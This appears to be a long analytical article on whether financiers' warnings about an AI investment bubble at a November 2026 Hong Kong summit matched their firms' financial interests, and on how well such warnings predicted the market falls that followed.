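Pimco also hedged against changes in interest rates, JRJ reported on the day of the summit. A fund can do this by selling government bond futures, which are contracts to deliver bonds later at a price agreed today, so the seller gains when bond prices fall. If higher rates reduce the value of the fund's AI bonds by $50 million, a well-matched hedge gains about $50 million. The fund still loses money if investors start to doubt that the borrower can repay. Higher US rates were the first trigger Roman named, and his firm had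 at least partly protected itself against them.

Because of these trades, his warning costs Pimco less than it would have a year earlier. The trades also make the warning more believable, because the firm gave up future interest payments by selling.

### What else did Pimco publish about AI?

Pimco's other statements in 2026 were mostly consistent with Roman's. At a forum in Shanghai in June, its president, Christian Stracke, called AI data centres an "absolute opportunity". Yicai's *PIMCO总裁：AI数据中心建设是“绝对机会”，审慎评估风控变量* (2026) reports that he considered speculative loans and sites with many tenants riskier than large, high-quality projects. He wanted to know who the tenants were and how they would pay, and said Pimco tested how each investment would perform if AI demand was weak and data centres stood empty.

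David Forgash, who runs Pimco's lending to heavily indebted companies, had urged caution in May about the riskier part of the market. Data-centre debt had grown from nothing to about 4% of the high-yield bond market in a year, and he said investors expected it to reach 10% within another two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pimco Says Junk Debt for Data Centers Diverging Into Two Markets* (2026). In August, Pimco credit strategist Lotfi Karoui went further and named an unwinding of AI spending as the biggest risk to markets and the economy, according to ION Analytics' *PIMCO multi-asset credit strategist on the AI infrastructure buildout versus adoption*.

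In September Karoui found little direct evidence that AI borrowing was driving up US government bond yields. But TMTPost's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应* reported that he identified six unexpectedly large or early bond sales after which the same companies' existing bonds fell unusually far. This gives Pimco another reason to dislike excessive financing, because surprise sales can reduce the value of bonds its clients already own.

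Two weeks after the summit, Pimco published a more hopeful forecast. On 10 November, bonds backed by data centres rented to hyperscalers yielded about 1.46 percentage points more than the hyperscalers' own comparable bonds, down from nearly 1.8 points in late September. According to JRJ's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026), Karoui expected the gap to narrow further because planning limits and higher costs would delay construction, so companies would sell fewer bonds. He thought the building programme would take longer and proceed less evenly, but would not shrink much.

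The forecast suited Pimco because it held such bonds. The gap had already narrowed by 0.34 percentage points, and a fall in yield of that size adds almost 4% to the price of a typical 20-year bond. The forecast also makes Roman's figure of $10 trillion in five years look less likely, since delays would spread the same borrowing over a longer period. He could still be right that some financing would fail, because the owner of a delayed data centre owes interest before collecting any rent.

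On 25 November, Pimco said the AI boom was making the American economy more vulnerable to shocks, which strengthened the case for US government bonds and other high-quality bonds, according to Cailianshe's *Pimco称AI带来的颠覆性风险提升债券吸引力* (2026). This argument matches the firm's commercial interest more closely than anything Roman said, because Pimco earns fees on the money it manages. At a fee of 0.5%, for example, another $10 billion in its bond funds would bring in $50 million a year.

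*Income Strategy Update* (Ivascyn and Gupta, 2026) had already recommended high-quality bonds in August, citing the AI boom, war in the Middle East and stress in private credit. A bond manager has a reason to recommend bonds in almost any conditions, so the November advice is weak evidence about AI.

Earlier in the year, around the start of the war with Iran, Ivascyn was reducing corporate debt and building up assets he could sell quickly, so that Pimco could buy if markets were disrupted, according to Metals Mine's *Bond Traders Already Had Their Hands Full, ‘Then a War Breaks Out’*. Such a chance came up in the autumn, when Pimco and Howard Marks's firm, Oaktree, bid for high-yield debt owned by Arini, a hedge fund with losses of 26% that needed to raise money, according to Hedgeweek's *Pimco and Oaktree eye Arini debt holdings*. The leaders of both firms were warning about AI while their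 firms were in a position to profit from other investors' trouble.

### What was Bain Capital selling?

Bain Capital made one of the most profitable investments of the AI boom and had sold all of it by July 2026. In 2018 it led a group that bought Toshiba's memory-chip business for $18 billion and renamed it Kioxia. AI then greatly increased demand for data storage. Kioxia's shares rose by more than 4,800% after the company went public in December 2024, according to JRJ's *股价暴涨48倍后功成身退！贝恩资本清仓铠侠控股，斩获私募史诗级AI暴利* (2026).

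Bain cut its stake in Kioxia from about 44% in December 2025 to 14% by mid-June, when the remaining shares were worth about $36 billion, and then sold the rest. *貝恩資本出清鎧俠持股 投資案獲利約2.5兆日圓* (吳, 2026) puts Bain's total gain at about 2.5 trillion yen, or roughly $16 billion. That looks too low for the whole investor group, given the value of the last 14% alone. The figure may cover only the gain to Bain's own funds.

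The sales meant that Connaughton could talk about high valuations in November without hurting the price of his firm's biggest AI success. They do not prove that Bain expected a crash, because private equity funds usually have to return their investors' money after about ten years, and Bain had owned Kioxia for eight.

The head of Bain Capital had more to lose in data centres. Bain sold the Chinese operator Chindata in January at a valuation of $4 billion, having taken it private for $3.16 billion in 2023. It kept a sister company, Bridge Data Centres, which operates in Malaysia, Thailand and India, and was trying to sell at least 40% of that business. Bain wanted a valuation of $5 billion for Bridge, but some bidders were considering $4 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Canada’s La Caisse in talks for stake in Bain’s Singapore-based Bridge Data* (2026). For a 40% stake, the difference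 is $400 million.

In October Bridge was also in talks with banks to increase an existing loan to about $6.6 billion, more than double its original size, according to TMTPost's *贝恩资本旗下Bridge Data Centres据悉拟将贷款规模扩大至66亿美元*. One extra percentage point of interest on that loan would cost $66 million a year. Connaughton's warning therefore didn't help Bain with buyers or lenders. It probably did little damage, because firms that spend months studying a company's contracts are unlikely to change their bids over two sentences at a conference. By 18 November the Canadian pension fund La Caisse was in advanced talks to buy a stake.

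Lower valuations would also help Bain as a buyer. In September it took a minority stake in Kahua, an American maker of AI construction-management software, at a valuation above $1 billion, according to PE Hub's *Bain Capital takes minority stake in Kahua at valuation above $1bn* (2026). But in November the Bridge sale gave Bain a more immediate reason to want high prices.

In August, Zhu Jia, a Bain partner who chairs its Greater China business, had made an argument similar to Connaughton's. He told Caixin that whether there was a bubble depended on whether companies could meet the market's expectations for putting AI to use. He thought large businesses would need time to adopt it, weak companies would disappear, and the long-term winners were still unknown. He was more hopeful than Connaughton about what was left to buy, because he saw plenty of room in both hardware and software and many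 uses still to be discovered.

Zhu's firm looks for deals and charges clients to pick winners, so his optimism and his uncertainty about who will win both suit its business. But his interview makes it less likely that Connaughton's warning was a stray remark or a mistranslation, because the two men asked nearly the same question three months apart.

### What did the banks and Blackstone earn from the boom?

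Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were lead underwriters of Anthropic's IPO and had important roles in SpaceX's $86.2 billion share sale in June, according to JRJ. An underwriter finds buyers for new shares and keeps a percentage of the money raised. JRJ does not give the fees, but the percentage is usually small in very large IPOs. Facebook's banks received about 1.1% in 2012. At 1%, the banks in the SpaceX sale would have shared $862 million, and those in Anthropic's IPO, which raised about $91 billion, would have shared $913 million.

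When Solomon told an audience of investors that good companies with good stories could still raise money at reasonable valuations, his bank was preparing to sell them shares in Anthropic. Anthropic priced the shares 15 days after the summit. He was right that the company could raise the money, but the sale doesn't show whether the price was reasonable.

Banks also need confident lenders, because a bank that arranges a large loan has to keep whatever part it cannot sell. Advisor Perspectives reported that some banks had trouble in late 2025 selling loans for Oracle-linked data centres. Morgan Stanley had particular reason to care because it ran the contest for the Meta deal, helped sell part of that debt and was one of the banks financing Anthropic's chips.

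This makes Pick's criticism of some AI projects' capital structures more notable, since it could make investors look harder at the deals his own bank was arranging. But he does not appear to have named any project, so he could have meant his competitors' deals. Solomon's admission that things would go wrong and some investors would lose money was also slightly against his interest, but it was too general to do him much harm.

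Gray's firm, Blackstone, had money in AI as both an owner and a lender. It led the junior loans for Anthropic's chips and backed the Michigan campus for Oracle. It also owned finished data centres, although in June it sold its majority stake in three Virginia sites to Digital Realty, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *Digital Realty Acquires Blackstone's Majority Stake in Three Virginia Data Centers* (2026). Selling completed buildings is normal for such a firm and is not a sign that it doubts AI.

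Gray's remarks fit these interests closely. According to 杨, he argued in October that people normally associate a bubble with companies that build first and wait for customers, whereas AI companies worried about building fast enough. In Hong Kong he again emphasised that demand exceeded supply, which is what an owner of data centres most needs investors to believe.

Gray and Roman shared a panel, but Gray's firm was a shareholder in the Michigan deal and Roman's was a bondholder. Shareholders supplied about $2.4 billion of the $16.3 billion and bondholders supplied $13.9 billion. If the campus became worth 20% more, the shareholders' stake would more than double, while the bondholders would receive only the payments they were already due from Oracle's rent. If it had to be sold for 20% less, the shareholders would lose their whole investment and the bondholders would lose about $800 million.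 Given these stakes, it was natural for Gray to talk about demand and for Roman to talk about what could go wrong.

### Whose remarks deserve more weight?

Listeners can learn less from a claim alone when the speaker has a financial interest in it. That is a reason to check the claim, but it does not make the claim false. Gray profited from saying that computing was scarce in 2026, but rising rental prices for AI chips confirmed that it was.

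A remark is more informative when it goes against the speaker's financial interest, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that AI financing is safe. A banker who earns fees from it would call it safe 95% of the time if it was and 80% of the time if it wasn't, so hearing the banker say so should raise the investor's estimate only to 54%. Now suppose the owner of a data centre that is up for sale would warn of a bubble 30% of the time if there was one and 5% of the time if there wasn't. If the investor thought a bubble was 50% likely, the owner's warning should raise that estimate to 86%.

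| Remark | The firm's position | Does it fit the firm's interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Roman: AI financing will become too much | Pimco still held AI debt, but had sold much of it and had money to lend | Partly |
| Roman: AI deals are attractive | Pimco owned AI debt and planned more deals | Yes |
| Connaughton: some AI valuations are very high | Bain was selling part of Bridge Data Centres | No |
| Solomon: good companies can still raise money | Goldman was helping to sell Anthropic's shares | Yes |
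| Pick: some projects have poor capital structures | Morgan Stanley arranged AI loans | No |
| Gray: demand runs well ahead of supply | Blackstone owned and financed AI infrastructure | Yes |

This test adds the most credibility to Connaughton's remark, but his was also the vaguest of the six. Bain's chairman could say that some unnamed AI companies were too expensive with little risk to the firm, because a buyer of Bridge could assume he meant other companies. A warning about Asian data centres would have been more useful to investors, but it would also have hurt Bain more.

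Roman's warning is harder to weigh because fear lowered the value of Pimco's old bonds but improved the terms it could get on new loans. The firm's trades are better evidence of what it believed than his words. It sold half of its largest AI holdings and refused to finance Anthropic's chips, but still put $4 billion into SpaceX. These decisions suggest that Pimco didn't expect the whole boom to collapse soon, but doubted that AI debt was safe regardless of price.

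## How well do such warnings predict a fall?

Warnings like Roman's and Connaughton's are poor guides to when prices will fall. Several financiers gave similar warnings at the November 2025 summit, and the S&P 500 rose by almost 12% before the next summit. Research on past booms suggests that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely, but investors who sell early can miss large gains. American shares fell sharply in the weeks after the 2026 warnings, then recovered more than half of the loss by early December.

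### Could either warning be proved wrong?

Almost no outcome could refute the warnings. Roman said AI financing would become too much "at some point", and Connaughton said some bubbles might eventually burst. If AI companies prospered until 2035 and crashed in 2036, both men could still say they had been right. Connaughton also named no company, so the failure of almost any few companies would support his claim.

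A forecast of a crash is likely to come true by chance if given enough time. An American industry's shares had about a 14% chance of falling by more than 40% in a randomly chosen two-year period since 1928, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017). If these periods were independent, the chance of at least one such crash would be 53% over ten years and 78% over twenty, even for an industry with no bubble.

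To test a warning, we need to know what to measure, how far it will fall and by when. Neither man gave all three. The versions below are invented but close to what the two men said.

| | Roman's warning | Connaughton's warning |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | AI companies that owe more than $10 billion | The 20 most highly valued AI companies on 3 November 2026 |
| Size | At least one misses a payment or has to renegotiate its debt | At least five lose half of their value |
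| Deadline | End of 2028 | End of 2028 |

The deadline allows for the time it takes to change construction plans. Timna Tanners, an analyst at the bank Wells Fargo, called current data-centre spending "pretty sticky" and expected the real test in 2028, according to Thoelcke (2026) in *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished*.

A vague warning can still be useful to a lender. Suppose a fund earns two percentage points a year more on an AI bond than on a safe one, and would lose 60% of its money in a default. The extra interest covers the expected loss if the chance of default is below about 3.3% a year. If Roman's warning persuades the fund that the chance is 5%, it can ask for three extra points instead of two, without knowing when a default might happen. A shareholder deciding whether to sell needs to know much more about the timing.

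### What did financiers warn of in November 2025?

Georges Elhedery, chief executive of HSBC, told the 2025 summit on 4 November that companies' spending on AI did not match their revenue from it. Newsio's *HSBC, General Atlantic CEOs flag AI capex-revenue mismatch, ‘irrational exuberance’* reported that he thought consumers were not ready to pay for AI, and that businesses would be cautious because productivity gains would take more than a year or two. He expected the revenue to arrive over about five years, probably later than investors hoped.

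William Ford, who runs the investment firm General Atlantic, was on the same panel and agreed. He thought AI would create new industries and make the economy more productive, but called this "a 10-, 20-year play". He saw a risk of wasted capital, overvaluation and irrational exuberance in the early years. He compared AI to railways and electricity, whose effects were hard to predict at first.

A year is too short to test either man's timetable, and the early evidence is mixed. OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn of 2026 fit Elhedery's view that revenue would disappoint investors, but Anthropic's rapid growth does not. Companies also kept raising their spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend more than $380 billion in 2025, and by the next summit the big technology companies were on course to spend nearly twice as much.

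David Solomon of Goldman Sachs said share prices would likely fall 10% to 20% within 12 to 24 months. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley said investors should welcome the possibility of falls of 10% to 15% that did not come from an economic shock, and called them a healthy development, according to Bloomberg (2025). Both men were also optimistic about dealmaking and China's recovery.

### Were the 2025 warnings right?

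How well such warnings predict a fall depends heavily on the date chosen. The table starts with the S&P 500's close on 4 November 2025, from myMotherLode's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 11/4/2025* (2025). The next two levels come from myMotherLode's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 11/18/2025* (2025) and WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 12/30/2025* (2025).

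| Close on | S&P 500 | Change since 4 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 6,772 | – |
| 18 November 2025 | 6,617 | −2.3% |
| 30 December 2025 | 6,894 | +1.8% |
| 3 November 2026 | 7,569 | +11.8% |
| 20 November 2026 | 6,910 | +2.1% |
| 4 December 2026 | 7,297 | +7.8% |

The warnings at the previous summit looked right after two weeks, but the S&P 500 had recovered by the end of that year. When Roman and Connaughton spoke on 3 November 2026, the index was up about 11.8% since that summit, not counting dividends. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had gained 8.7% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 10%.

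The S&P 500 then fell as Solomon had described, dropping 11.6% between its high on 6 October and 20 November 2026, according to Ro (2026), in *Dear Diary, November 2026 has been brutal*. Shares had also fallen in March, but probably by less. On 20 November the VIX, which measures how much option traders expect the S&P 500 to swing, reached its highest level in a year.

The fall from the October high was within Solomon's range and came about twelve and a half months after he spoke. A 10% fall from the day of his forecast would have taken the index to about 6,094, but on 20 November it was still more than 800 points above that. Someone who sold after hearing him would have paid 2% more to buy back in, even after one of the worst weeks in years.

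Investors in technology shares had more reason to heed the warnings. On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite was 3.1% lower than on 4 November 2025, so someone who sold on the earlier date could have bought back at a lower price and kept a year's interest on the cash. Two weeks later the index was 3.6% above its 4 November 2025 level, and much of that advantage had gone.

A correct forecast of a 10% fall is weak evidence of skill. *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, notes that falls of this size, called corrections, have happened regularly for more than a century. If half of all two-year periods contained a correction, someone who predicted one for every period would be right half the time without knowing anything about the market.

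### How often does a steep rise end in a crash?

Eugene Fama, a Nobel-winning economist, doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. He defines a bubble as an irrational strong rise in prices that implies a predictable strong decline, and argues that prices do not usually do badly after a steep rise. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested his claim on American industries in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019).

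They looked for industries whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To leave out industries that were only recovering from a slump, they generally also required a return of at least 50% over five years. They found 40 such episodes since 1928. They counted a crash if the industry's shares then fell by at least 40% at some point within two years.

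Of the 40 booms, 21 ended in a crash. The risk rose with the size of the boom. Industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points crashed 20% of the time, compared with 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150 points.

Fama was still right about average returns. In the two years after the signal, the booming industries did about as well as the broader market, because some that did not crash kept rising quickly. Health-care shares more than doubled in the two years to April 1978, then gained over 65% a year on average for the next three years. At that pace, someone who sold $100 of them in April 1978 missed a rise to about $450.

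Selling early meant missing further gains even when a crash did come. Greenwood and colleagues found that in the 21 episodes that crashed, prices peaked six months after the signal on average, and had risen another 30% by then. An investor with $100 in such an industry at the signal would have had $130 at the peak and $78 after a 40% fall. Selling at the signal would have saved $22, but the investor would first have missed half a year of rising prices.

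Crashes can be common without making average returns poor, as the same numbers show. Suppose the market turns $100 into $116 over two years. If 53% of booming industries end at $78, the other 47% must end at an average of about $159 for the group to match the market. An investor who sells cannot know in advance whether they are avoiding the loss or giving up the gain.

The sample is too small to give a precise estimate. Even if all 40 episodes were independent, the true chance of a crash could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. The uncertainty is wider than that because four of the episodes were parts of the same dot-com boom. The economists also tested industries abroad from 1985 to 2014 and again found a higher risk of a crash but no unusually low average returns, which makes the American result more credible.

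Booms were more likely to end in a crash when prices had become more volatile, companies were issuing many new shares, the rise had sped up, and newer companies' shares had risen faster than older ones'. The record share sales by SpaceX, Alphabet and Anthropic in 2026 fit the pattern of heavy share issuance. Revenue growth was not a useful guide in the American sample, so rapid growth at AI companies is not by itself a reason to expect their shares to hold up.

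The 53% figure does not apply to American technology shares in general. The Nasdaq Composite gained less than 9% in the year to 3 November 2026. To double over two years, it would have needed a gain of about 84% in the previous year, and it rose far less than that. Some parts of the AI industry rose much more than the index. The memory-chip maker Kioxia, for example, gained 4,800%. For these parts, a crash was a serious possibility with or without the warnings in Hong Kong.

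### What happened after 3 November 2026?

Technology shares began to slide before the two men spoke. The Nasdaq 100 had entered a correction on 2 November, as Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026) reported, after chip shares fell 7.2% the previous Friday. The warnings evidently did not frighten American investors on 3 November. American trading opened hours after Roman's panel that day, and both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite rose, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks trade mixed as chips rebound* (2026). Broadcom and AMD, two big AI chip companies, each gained more than 3%.

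| Close on | S&P 500, change since 3 November | Nasdaq Composite, change since 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | +1.6% | +1.4% |
| 13 November | −0.1% | −0.9% |
| 20 November | −8.7% | −10.9% |
| 1 December | −2.2% | −2.3% |
| 4 December | −3.6% | −4.7% |

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge following midterm elections, oil plunge* (2026) reported that shares rose on 4 November as investors reacted to the midterm elections, with Apple and Microsoft reaching record highs. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% the next day. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) cited worries about data-centre policy and AI valuations but found no proof that the election was the only cause. By 13 November the S&P 500 had returned almost exactly to its level on the day of the warnings (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed*, 2026).

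The worst week followed, with the S&P 500 losing 8.6% in five days and entering a correction on 20 November. Nvidia fell 14% that day after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). By then Nvidia had lost more than 40% since 6 October, which would count as a crash if the definition for industries applied to single companies.

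Shares recovered in the last week of November, but the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026). The recovery continued on 1 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026).

AI shares fell again on 4 December, after news that OpenAI had missed a revenue target. CoreWeave lost 12% and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) and Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). More S&P 500 shares rose than fell that day. Investors were selling AI companies rather than shares in general, which fits Connaughton's doubts about some valuations.

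Commentators disagreed about what the sharp drop in AI shares meant. David Trainer, who heads the research firm New Constructs, told the Associated Press that the bubble was popping and the decline had much further to go. The technology analyst Dan Ives blamed the drop on panic and thought investors were wrong to sell.

### Did the causes match Roman's triggers?

Higher interest rates were the only one of Roman's three triggers that clearly played a part. Investors sold shares on 19 November because they feared further rate rises by the Federal Reserve, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026). But on 20 November and 4 December, two of the worst days for AI shares, government bond yields fell as investors looked for safety, so rising yields cannot explain those losses.

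The war in the Middle East, Roman's second trigger, became less of a threat to energy prices. Brent crude fell from about $104 a barrel on 3 November to $91.63 on 4 December, despite new attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. His third trigger, a eurozone crisis, did not happen.

Much of the bad news had nothing to do with financing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November in a scandal over the suspected diversion of its chips to China, and returned within weeks. Ro also lists a run of technology outages and the Democrats' election victory among the events that shook investors' confidence. AI shares might therefore have fallen in November even if everything Roman said in Hong Kong had been wrong.

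### Did lenders pull back?

Roman warned about financing, so loans and bonds are a better test of his remark than share prices. AI companies kept borrowing heavily in November, and Anthropic completed the largest IPO on record. Its shares rose 17% on their first day, while the S&P 500 fell 2%, but briefly dropped below the offer price the following week.

The extra yield on bonds backed by hyperscalers' data centres had narrowed by 10 November. The worst of the selling came later, so this narrowing is weak evidence of how lenders reacted to it.

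The falls in CoreWeave's and Oracle's shares are more worrying for lenders, because both companies depend heavily on borrowed money. If a company's shares fall from $100 to $60, it has to sell 83 million new shares instead of 50 million to raise $5 billion. Its owners may then prefer to borrow more or postpone building, neither of which makes its existing loans safer.

### How much can a single month prove?

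The S&P 500 fell 3.6% between 3 November and 4 December, less than it fell on 5 November alone. If the index typically moved 1% a day at random, it would typically end up about 4.7% from its starting point after the period's 22 trading days, so a 3.6% fall is well within the expected range. Daily moves in November were often much larger than 1%, which would widen that range.

Greenwood and colleagues checked whether each boom crashed within two years, a time limit they considered demanding. By that standard, the 2026 warnings could not fairly be judged before November 2028. Roman's warning may need longer, because a weak borrower can look healthy until its debt falls due.
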